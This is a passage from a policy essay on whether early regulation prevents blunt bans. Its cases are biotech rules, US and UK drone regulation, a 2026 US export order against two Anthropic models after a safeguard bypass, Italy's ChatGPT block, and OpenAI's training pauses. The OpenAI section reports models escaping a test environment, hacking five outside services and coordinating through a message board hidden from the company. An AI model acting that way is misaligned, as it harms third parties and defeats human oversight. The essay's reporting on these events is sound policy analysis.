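The stem cell limits therefore fall outside the backlash cycle, but they are evidence against the fourth link, because an early, targeted rule became a halt once politicians had a reason to allow one.

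NIH's handling of recombinant DNA in the same decade is a better case for early rules. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species, until someone had assessed the danger. NIH had a review committee and interim rules by February 1975. By 1977 several towns had passed moratoria, and members of Congress introduced sixteen bills over a few years. Observers thought a federal law was certain, but Congress never passed one, and NIH relaxed its rules as the evidence of danger faded. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without proper approval. He lost his chairmanship and several grants, and NIH extended its committee's reviews to gene therapy. The committee had considered 149 gene therapy trials by the end of 1996.

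A scandal occurred when a regulator with expertise was already at work, and the response was narrow, which is close to what advocates of early rules predict. Cook-Deegan contrasts this with embryo research, where no experiment could settle the moral status of an embryo. Experiments could show whether recombinant bacteria were dangerous, and the two sides had less to argue about as the results came in.

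Britain's licensing system proved easier to adjust when the science changed. In his 1997 paper, Cook-Deegan described a proposed treatment that would replace faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, with healthy ones from another woman's egg. Many laws against inherited genetic changes would forbid the treatment, although the legislators had never imagined it, and he called it a possible lesson in "the dangers of premature bans". British law forbade it too, until Parliament voted in 2015, by 382 to 128 in the Commons, to let the authority license it. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in 2025. In December 2015, Congress added a sentence to another spending bill that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering such a treatment, and it has renewed that sentence every year since.

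## Drone rules in the United States and Britain

American embryo researchers lost federal money because officials let a review board lapse. Official inaction had a wider effect on companies that wanted to fly drones. Nobody had written a rule for small drones, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took this to mean that businesses could not fly them. The delay therefore acted as a ban for about seven years, and no accident had preceded it.

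This could happen because aviation law prohibits flight by default. An aircraft and its pilot both need certificates before flying, whereas AI companies may release a model unless a law forbids it.

### The notice of 2007

The policy appeared in the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007), a two-page notice. Nobody could fly a drone in American airspace "without specific authority", and how to get that authority depended on who was flying:

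- Government bodies, such as the armed forces and the border patrol, could apply for certificates. The FAA had issued more than 50 in two years.
- Hobbyists could rely on safety guidance from 1981, which advised them to stay below 400 feet and away from spectators.
- Companies needed an airworthiness certificate, as they would for any other aircraft. The FAA was issuing only experimental ones, had granted five, and did not let the holders fly for payment.

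Some firms had been flying drones under the hobby guidance, which the FAA now said had never applied to them. Private pilots welcomed the notice. Their association had been pressing the agency to keep unregulated drones away from other aircraft, according to AOPA's *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007).

The FAA's restriction on commercial drone use was very blunt because it depended on whether money was involved, which has little to do with danger. A hobbyist could film a field with a two-pound drone, but a surveyor could not film the same field with the same drone for a client. The FAA was studying a possible new category for small, slow drones that stay within the operator's sight, but it set no date for finishing.

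The FAA had reasons to be careful, but they applied just as much to the hobbyists it left alone. Its radar could not detect small drones, and as late as 2016 it did not know what would happen if a jet engine sucked one in.

### Congress sets deadlines

In February 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to open the skies to civil drones and gave it a timetable.

| Duty | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
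| Set up a programme at six test ranges | August 2012 | The FAA had released no plan by early September |
| Decide whether some low-risk drones could fly before the rules were ready | August 2012 | The FAA first used this power for commercial operators in September 2014 |
| Finish a rule for small drones | August 2014, if each earlier step was on time | The FAA issued it in June 2016 |
| Bring civil drones safely into the national airspace | 30 September 2015 | The FAA missed the date |

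The FAA missed the first of these deadlines five days after its acting head said it would meet its goals (Magnuson, 2012, *FAA misses first unmanned Aviation deadline*). When it missed the last, a spokesperson said the work had to proceed "on an incremental basis" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2015). So even an early statute that tells an agency to write rules may not produce any for years. The date that matters to a company or an inspector is when the rules under a law take effect, although advocates of early AI laws tend to count the date the law passes.

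In the same law, Congress barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft flown strictly as a hobby and under a recognised club's safety guidelines. Lawmakers wanted to protect a harmless pastime, which looked sensible in 2012. Within three years, shops were selling hundreds of thousands of cheap camera drones to people who had never joined a flying club.

### The Pirker case

The FAA's ban on commercial drones was weak because the agency had never put it through the formal process for making binding rules, as one pilot's case showed. In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a small foam aircraft around the University of Virginia to take pictures for a paying client. The FAA alleged that he had flown it through a tunnel with cars in it and straight at a person on a pavement, who had to dodge. In June 2013 the agency sought a $10,000 penalty under the general rule against careless or reckless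 flying.

In March 2014 a judge dismissed the case. He held that the FAA had no enforceable rule for model aircraft and that the 2007 notice was a policy statement that could not bind the public, according to the law firm Wiley's *Ruling on Drone Regulation is Only Minor Setback for FAA*. If every flying object were legally an aircraft, he reasoned, the agency could prosecute someone for throwing a paper plane. The FAA had considered all commercial drone flights forbidden until it wrote a rule, but the judge thought it could not punish even a dangerous flight without one.

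The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals in such cases, reversed the decision that November. It held in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014) that an aircraft is any device used for flight, manned or unmanned, so the rule against reckless flying covered Pirker's drone. The board decided only that question and sent the case back for a hearing on how he had flown. Pirker settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting guilt, the law firm Thompson Coburn (2015) reported. The case therefore ended without resolving whether the notice could stop a company from flying carefully for money.

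### Exemptions, one company at a time

Meanwhile the FAA had begun to let some companies fly drones. Until September 2014 only the oil company BP could do so, over a small area of Alaska, according to Fortune (2014). Seven film companies applied on 27 May with their trade association's support, and six got permission on 25 September. The Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces FAA Exemptions for Commercial UAS* (2014) lists the conditions. The operators had to hold private pilot certificates, keep the drone in sight, fly only over a closed set and inspect the aircraft before each flight, and they could not fly at night. Another 40 applications were pending.

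*FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that an application for an exemption could at first take as long as 215 days. In 2015 the FAA hired contractors to compare each new request with those it had already granted and to approve the similar ones quickly. It granted 34 exemptions in March 2015 and 314 in May, and the total had passed 5,500 by the summer of 2016.

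Under the faster process, the FAA hardly reviewed individual cases any more. It did not check whether applicants understood or met the conditions of their exemptions, and the auditors found one operator flying without the required pilot's licence. It recorded only the mailing address on the application, which was often that of the applicant's lawyer. Safety inspectors had two online courses on drones, both out of date. The FAA had in effect turned its exemptions into a general rule without the public comment or inspections that should come with one.

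Britain shows that the long US prohibition was avoidable. Its Civil Aviation Authority had required permission for paid drone flights since 2010, and several hundred operators had it by early 2015. British officials were no less worried about collisions, but small businesses could complete their application process.

### What Part 107 allows

The default prohibition for small commercial drones ended on 29 August 2016, when Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations took effect. The rule is set out in the FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). The agency had received more than 4,600 comments on its draft. Anyone can now fly a drone of under 55 pounds for business, without an exemption or an airworthiness certificate, on these main conditions:

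- The pilot, or someone supervising, is at least 16, has passed a knowledge test and a security check, and holds a remote pilot certificate. The FAA put the cost at about $150.
- Someone can see the drone with the naked eye throughout the flight.
- It stays below 400 feet (or within 400 feet of a structure) and below 100 miles an hour.
- It gives way to other aircraft, and the pilot gets permission from air traffic control before flying in the controlled airspace around airports.
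- The pilot checks it before each flight and reports any accident that causes serious injury or at least $500 of damage.

The original rule also banned flights at night and over bystanders, but operators could ask the FAA to waive these and most other limits if they could show the flight would be safe. By spring 2017 the agency had received more than 1,000 such requests and granted more than 300, according to The Robot Report. In 2021 it allowed many flights at night and over people without a waiver, and required most drones to broadcast an identifying signal.

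Part 107 is a targeted rule. Its limits are based on the danger of hitting an aircraft or a person, and careful operators can get a waiver from a limit that doesn't fit their case. The rule also partly supports the case for waiting for evidence. Its conditions largely matched those the FAA had attached to its exemptions, according to a law firm's bulletin on JD Supra (2016), so the agency had two years of practice before it wrote the rule. But the FAA could have started that practice in 2007, and it could have gathered much more information from the 5,500 operators. The country had 481,760 certified remote pilots by November 2025, according to the FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025).

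### Crashes and sightings in the United States

The FAA had plenty of opportunities to ban drones after incidents, but it did not do so when a small drone crashed in the grounds of the White House in January 2015. *FAA Settles Case Testing Legality of Commercial Drone Ban* (2015), by the privacy group EPIC, mentions the crash as a new worry but also notes that the FAA was still granting exemptions. Four weeks later the agency published its draft of Part 107.

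Reports by pilots and others of drones near other aircraft were also rising quickly, from 238 in 2014 to more than 1,100 in 2015. Scovel (2017), the transport department's inspector general, told Congress that there had been over 1,400 in the nine months to September 2016, the period in which Part 107 took effect. The government responded to the sightings mainly by requiring owners to register their drones from December 2015, and more than 500,000 registered within a year.

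In 2012 Congress barred the FAA from making new rules for hobbyists, so in 2017 an appeals court struck down the rule that required them to register their drones. Congress restored registration later that year and repealed the 2012 clause in 2018. Dickinson and Frazier could fairly cite the clause as an early law that protected the wrong thing, although Congress took only six years to undo it.

These events are a weak test of the claim that delaying regulation leads to blunt bans. No airliner had crashed, so public alarm was mild. The FAA also had little left to prohibit, since it already considered business flights illegal and Congress had barred it from regulating hobby flights.

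Two later scares were a better test because drones were by then widespread and legal, and neither led to a general ban. In late 2024 thousands of people reported mysterious drones over New Jersey. Federal agencies concluded that the sightings were a mixture of lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars. The FAA barred drones from parts of the state for a month and let the order expire. On 29 April 2026 the crew of a United Airlines flight reported hitting a drone at 3,000 feet on the approach to San Diego. Autonomy Global's *Certified Isn't the Same as Competent* (2026) reports that the FAA and the airline found no physical evidence of a collision, and counts 1,860 sightings in the past year.

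Congress focused on misuse. In December 2025 it passed the SAFER SKIES Act, which gave states the power to detect and disable threatening drones, a power that only a few federal bodies had held before (Autonomy Global, *U.S. Drone Rules Go Hardline*, 2026). Police who can disable a dangerous drone have less reason to ground other drones.

### Gatwick, December 2018

On the evening of 19 December 2018, staff at Gatwick, London's second airport, reported drones near the runway. The airport stopped flights, and new reports kept interrupting attempts to restart them until 21 December. The government called in the army. About 1,000 flights were cancelled or diverted, affecting some 140,000 passengers.

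Nobody has established who was responsible, or even proved that there was a drone. A police officer said that weekend that there might never have been one. DroneLife (2018) reported that Sussex Police then insisted there had been, citing 67 witness statements from passengers, police officers, airport staff and others. A £50,000 reward brought no conviction. Detectives arrested two people, released them without charge, and closed the case in September 2019.

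On 7 January 2019 the transport secretary, Chris Grayling, told Parliament that the no-fly zone around airports would grow from 1 kilometre to about 5, with extra strips at the ends of runways. Arab News' *Britain to expand drone exclusion zone after Gatwick chaos* carried the announcement, and the larger zone took effect on 13 March. The timing suggests that the incident caused the change, but the government had been working on drones for some time:

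- The 1-kilometre zone and a 400-foot height limit had been in force since 30 July 2018.
- Parliament had already approved compulsory registration and an online test for drone owners, to begin in November 2019.
- The government had opened a public consultation on further drone laws that July, and Grayling made his announcement as part of its response.

So Gatwick probably sped up a tightening of the rules that was already under way. It may also have made the zone larger, though the record isn't enough to tell. The restrictions were narrow, since drones could still fly over most of the country and operators could ask an airport's control tower for permission to fly nearby.

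This is decent evidence for early rules. Ministers could widen an existing zone and respond to a consultation, so they did not need to invent a policy in the week before Christmas. It is less clear that the wider zone dealt with the problem. As Grayling said, flying drones at Gatwick was already illegal, and someone willing to break a 1-kilometre limit would break a 5-kilometre one. New police powers to make operators land their drones and to search for equipment were more relevant, but Parliament did not pass them until April 2021.

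The blunt response was closing the runway, which the airport did before any minister had made a decision. Its managers couldn't tell whether a reported drone was real or where it was, so the only safe choice was to stop all flights. By 8 January 2019, airports had begun to buy detection equipment, and when a drone was reported at Heathrow that day, the airport halted departures for about an hour. One case doesn't prove that better equipment made the difference, but an authority that can't locate a hazard has little choice but to treat every flight as dangerous.

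### The ban on new foreign-made drones

The broadest American restriction on drones since 2016 did not follow a prominent incident. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its "Covered List" of security risks. Companies need FCC approval to sell any device that uses radio, and new models on the list can't get it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, this bars companies from importing, marketing or selling those models, even when an American firm owns the foreign factory.

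Congress had planned a narrower restriction. A defence law of December 2024 ordered a security review of two Chinese makers, DJI and Autel, and required the FCC to list their equipment if no agency finished the review within a year. The FCC acted a day before that deadline, relying on a wider security finding about all foreign drones that it had received the previous day (Holland & Knight, 2026). Wiley's note to clients, *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action* (2025), described how unusual this was.

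This counts against the fourth link, that earlier rules would have made the response narrower. In a calm period, lawmakers had written a rule naming the companies that worried them, but officials went far beyond it when it was about to take effect.

Officials had some grounds for a broader rule, because a company can evade one that names two brands by selling the same machine under a third name. The FCC (2025) stressed the danger from criminals, terrorists and hostile foreign actors ahead of the 2026 World Cup and other large events. But the list also covered drones from allied countries, and it exempted models that the FCC had already approved. People could keep flying approved Chinese drones, so the order did little about whatever risk those drones posed during the World Cup. The FCC also advertised the decision as a way to "Unleash American Drone Dominance", which suggests that it was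 partly meant to help domestic manufacturers.

Sixteen days after the ban, the FCC exempted drones on a list that the Pentagon had already vetted, and products that count as American under federal purchasing rules, as Wiley reported in *FCC Issues Exemptions, Clarifications for Sweeping Prohibition of Foreign-Made Drones* (2026). Other makers can apply to the defence or homeland security department for conditional approval. In March the FCC exempted several more named products on that basis, but only until 30 December 2026, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The ban has no end date. It began as a blunt ban, and officials have been adding exemptions since. This resembles the last stage of the backlash cycle, although no accident or public panic set off the ban.

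### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107 kept the default ban on flying a drone beyond its operator's sight, which makes drones of little use for delivering parcels across a city or inspecting a pipeline dozens of miles long. Operators have to apply for a waiver or a special certificate to fly farther.

The FAA has proposed Part 108, a separate rule for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The agency had been working on it for more than four years when it announced a draft in August 2025, according to FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. Companies would no longer have to apply case by case. In return, they would need training programmes, detailed records and cybersecurity measures, and some staff would have to pass a government security assessment (DLA Piper, 2025).

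The proposal drew nearly 3,100 comments, and more than half concerned which aircraft must give way, according to AirData, a company that sells drone software. Under Part 107 the drone always yields. The draft would have given drones priority over some low-flying planes and helicopters that do not broadcast their position. Private pilots saw this as a threat to their lives, while drone companies argued that they could not avoid aircraft they could not detect. The FAA reopened comments on this rule for two weeks in January 2026.

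In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to finish the Part 108 rule within 240 days. DLA Piper took that to mean 2 April 2026, and the news site DroneXL (2026) took it to mean 1 February. The agency missed both dates and sent the final text to the White House for review on 10 July (Harrison 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Congress had set its own deadline of 7 December 2026 (Gayed 2026, *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule*). The rule was still under review on 3 December (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

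DroneXL attributes the delay to the dispute over right of way, not to "bureaucratic drift". That is a fair defence of the FAA, because a mistake here could kill people and more evidence would help answer the question. Still, the delay falls almost entirely on companies that want to use drones. Until the FAA decides, a company that wants to fly a drone along a pipeline has to ask for special permission, while private pilots keep the priority they have always had.

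## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals everywhere from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. This is the closest AI test of the backlash cycle so far, because Congress had passed no law on frontier models, officials became alarmed about a specific danger, and a sweeping restriction followed within days.

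### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It encouraged developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The arrangement was voluntary and expressly avoided licensing. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) credited this approach to the investor David Sacks, who had been advising Trump on AI.

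Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards that block dangerous requests, especially for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Government testers had tried to break Fable's safeguards before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

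Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government. An administration official told Axios that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, and some of Anthropic's own staff.

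The order allowed Americans to keep using the two models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the company shut off access for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

Anthropic's engineers then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

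### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a single company that it needs a licence to export something. These letters take effect immediately, with no public comment. The department had used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

He cited two powers. One is a regulation on exports to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other is a clause in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that clause before.

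Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that this reason fits the order badly, because the regulation covers a short list of countries while the order covered every foreigner, including British and Japanese users. Lutnick also did not explain which military use the models made possible.

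It is also doubtful that letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. The user receives only answers, and the model's weights never leave Anthropic's computers. Under American law, handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as a "deemed export", but the department had explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it. It had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

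The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called the legal framework plausible because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained what someone needs for a cyberattack. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

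### What each side said about notice and danger

According to Sacks, as Rozenshtein reports, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic showed officials a serious flaw, and the government asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks says Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

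Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It described the bypass as narrow, saying the technique had found a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It added that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost every new release.

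These accounts differ more about how serious the danger was than about what happened. Officials may have asked for a withdrawal, and Anthropic may have refused because it thought the request disproportionate. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked when officials had first raised the problem, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the flaw, and what would end the restriction.

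In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the decision because the law did not require it for this kind of letter. He said the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks and not on "a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body. Anthropic says researchers at the center tested Fable's safeguards before and after the fix and thought them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers did little to support the case for an emergency, though we have only Anthropic's word for what they thought.

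### The terms of release

The letter of 26 June let the approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick credited "significant progress" in the talks but kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and quick warning of serious bypasses. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to help write a common industry standard. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s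 Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that Lutnick had dropped the licence requirement in exchange for such commitments.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported Lutnick's announcement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order that avoided any system of approvals.

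### How blunt the order was

The order was far broader than the hazard in one respect and possibly too narrow in another. The concern was a gap in Fable's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards to begin with and went only to trusted partners, so a way around Fable's safeguards revealed little about it. The order also cut off allied governments and companies that were using the models for defence.

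But other companies' models stayed on sale. Anthropic reran the one demonstration in Amazon's report that showed how to exploit a flaw, and every model it tried could match it, including its own smallest model and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If those results are right, the order kept Chinese spies from a capability they could already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

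On the Friday evening, officials knew of one bypass and could not be sure it wouldn't lead to worse ones, so it was reasonable to hold Fable back over a weekend while engineers looked into it. The case for keeping the restriction so wide got weaker with each day of joint testing.

Anthropic could apply for licences case by case, but this was no use to a service with customers all over the world. The ban on foreign staff was especially awkward because, as Rozenshtein noted, it could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The list of 26 June was the first exemption that worked.

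The order applied until further notice, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), and officials gave different conditions for lifting it. One told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could not meet that condition, but other officials gave it one it could meet, saying the limits would be lifted once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026).

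The order was blunt on all three measures, but it lasted eighteen days. Germany's reactors never restarted, and the European halt on GM crops lasted more than five years. Ball points out that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months, so eighteen days offline was expensive, but that doesn't make the order persistent.

### Lack of a process, a quarrel, or a real danger

The lack of a legal process for blocking a model best explains the form of the order. Officials could either ask Anthropic to withdraw Fable or use export law. Export law treats people differently by nationality, so an official who wanted a company to repair a safeguard ended up writing an order about foreigners. A statute written for blocking models could have required officials to show their evidence, let the company respond, and set conditions for the model's return.

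A statute might not have kept Fable online. The law Amodei had asked for that same month would let the government block a model that failed its tests, and blocking Fable would also have taken it away from everyone. Testing before release might not have caught the problem either. Government testers had worked on Fable for weeks, and the bypass still came to light within three days of the launch.

The lack of rules was at least partly deliberate. In May 2025 the administration scrapped a Biden-era rule that put model weights under export control, although that rule would not have covered customers who only send questions to a model. In June 2026 it chose to do without a licensing system.

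The administration's quarrel with Anthropic is a second explanation. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon made it the first American firm to be labelled a "supply chain risk". Anthropic was still fighting the label in court when Lutnick's letter arrived. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

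Some facts count against reading the order as a vendetta against Anthropic. The warning came from Amazon, which stands to lose money when Anthropic does. Officials had reportedly cleared Fable for release only days before the order, and they let it return within three weeks. They also asked OpenAI, with which they had no quarrel, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. But they threatened only Anthropic with prosecution. Ball said at the time that he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme hawkishness about national security, and that it was "cartoonish" either way (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

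The general security concern was also real. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Kahn quoted a security researcher who thought the company had brought this on itself by describing its product as a weapon in its publicity. But a dangerous model whose safeguard has one small gap is a much smaller problem than one with no safeguard, and officials have published nothing to show that the gap was large.

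The security worry probably explains why the government acted that week, and the missing process explains why it acted so clumsily. The quarrel may explain why a refusal led to a threat of criminal charges when it might have led to another meeting. One case isn't enough to separate these causes. The public showed hardly any alarm beforehand, since most people seem to have learned of the bypass from the order. Ball had predicted in 2024 that a threatened government would lash out, and in June 2026 it did so without any push from voters.

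### Opponents of regulation who objected

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want less AI regulation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected in *The Fable Fiasco* that the government had acted on a third party's claim, without published criteria or notice. It said the order amounted to the mandatory clearance that the president had just disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary scheme. It also noted that Americans could still pass the model's answers to foreigners.

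Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of R Street disagree with Anthropic's regulatory strategy but called this use of export controls "arbitrary, unexplained". They expected it to make companies slow to release new models, according to *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*.

These critics support the claim that improvised control is crude, though they had no wish to help Anthropic's case for a statute and don't share its remedy. R Street wants predictability, which a government could also provide by promising not to block models at all. Ruling out licensing on 2 June came close to such a promise, but it lasted ten days.

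### Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023

Italy had a suitable law when it blocked ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante's published reasons were that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, and that the Garante saw no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models. It also said ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages, and it mentioned a fault ten days earlier that had exposed some users' chats and payment details.

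OpenAI responded much as Anthropic did three years later. It could not easily comply with the order for some of its users, so it blocked access for the whole country.

On 11 April the Garante gave OpenAI until the end of the month to publish a proper privacy notice, let people correct or delete their data and object to its use in training, change its legal grounds for processing, and ask users their age. OpenAI had longer to run a publicity campaign and introduce a full age-checking system. It made the first changes, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

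| Restriction | Who lost access | Who could carry on | Way to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| US letter, 12 June 2026 | All foreign nationals on paper, everyone in practice | Anyone the department licensed, case by case | None stated |
| US letter, 26 June 2026 | The public, and organisations not on the list | Listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | None stated |
| Italian order, 30 March 2023 | Everyone in Italy | Nobody | When OpenAI complied with privacy law |
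| Italian terms, 11 April 2023 | Everyone in Italy | Nobody | When OpenAI took the listed steps, due by 30 April |

Within Italy, the block on ChatGPT was at least as broad as the American order, and it lasted about ten days longer, even though the Italian regulator was acting under an existing law. Data protection authorities in France, Germany and Spain had the same European law, but they made inquiries and left ChatGPT running. The law therefore didn't determine whether a country blocked ChatGPT, much as the EU's approval law for GM crops didn't determine whether a country banned them.

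The law did improve what came afterwards. Within twelve days OpenAI had a public list of conditions it could meet without negotiations between ministers and chief executives, whereas Anthropic's customers had to guess what the conditions were. On this evidence, advocates of early rules can promise at most a quicker explanation and a clearer way out of a ban, which is less valuable than preventing one but still quite valuable.

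### OpenAI's pauses of August and September

In July 2026, in a worse incident than the Fable bypass, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI staff later said the agents had been working together for months, leaving notes for one another on a message board the company didn't know about. The press reported this widely, and Senator Sanders used it to argue for banning superintelligence.

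OpenAI immediately stopped its models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It said another reason was that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety policy labels "Critical". Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the policy had committed OpenAI to pause development at that level. This was a trigger rule, which is agreed in advance and takes effect only when a defined event or capability appears.

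A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the pause in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI's August announcement mentions no government order. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September the company was rolling out Astra, which it had by then rated a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI kept control of its release dates after its models attacked five outside services, while the company affected by the June order lost a product over a bypass that had apparently hurt nobody.

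The quarrel with Anthropic is an obvious explanation, but there are others. OpenAI stopped on its own, so officials had less to demand. The attack came from models inside OpenAI's laboratory, so an export order against foreign customers would not have addressed it. By then both companies had working contacts with government testers. Whatever the reason, any count of cases should include this one, in which a country with no federal AI law had a frightening, well-publicised incident and did not respond with a ban.

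A company's voluntary pause is a weak substitute for a rule. OpenAI decided what to pause and when to resume, and it had not yet published a full technical report on the attack when it announced its new safeguards. It estimated that the extra monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing bill for the monitored work. A company under more financial pressure might decide not to pay for it.

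### The White House Accord

The executive order of 2 June had told agencies to set up a formal process to assess models' hacking abilities, with a deadline in August. In September a coalition was still asking the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, so that Congress could use it to draft a law (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). By then OpenAI was also asking for a law. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) and wrote that the greater risk was now "waiting too long".

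Congress did not pass one. On 29 September Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed the White House Accord instead. It contained four commitments and no dates. A White House task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and on 3 December it agreed a timetable with the companies:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls.
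- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That fairly describes what OpenAI's models did in July, so the Accord at least responds to a stated hazard. But it is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. It also does less than some state laws already require.

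None of the dated commitments covers when the government may order a company to withdraw a model, or what officials would have to prove first. Officials still have the export letter for ordering a withdrawal. Kessler told the House in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

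## Which AI rules to make first, and which to hold ready

Whether to make AI rules early depends on how likely a serious incident is, how governments react to one, and what the rules cost. A short inequality combines the three. Early rules pay if

(p0 − p1)H + (p0q0 − p1q1)B > R

p is the chance of a serious incident over some period, and q is the chance that an incident, if one happens, leads to a blunt ban. A 0 marks the value without early rules, and a 1 the value with them. H is the harm from the incident, B is the cost of the ban, and R is the cost of the early rules, including compliance work, slower products and the regulator's budget.

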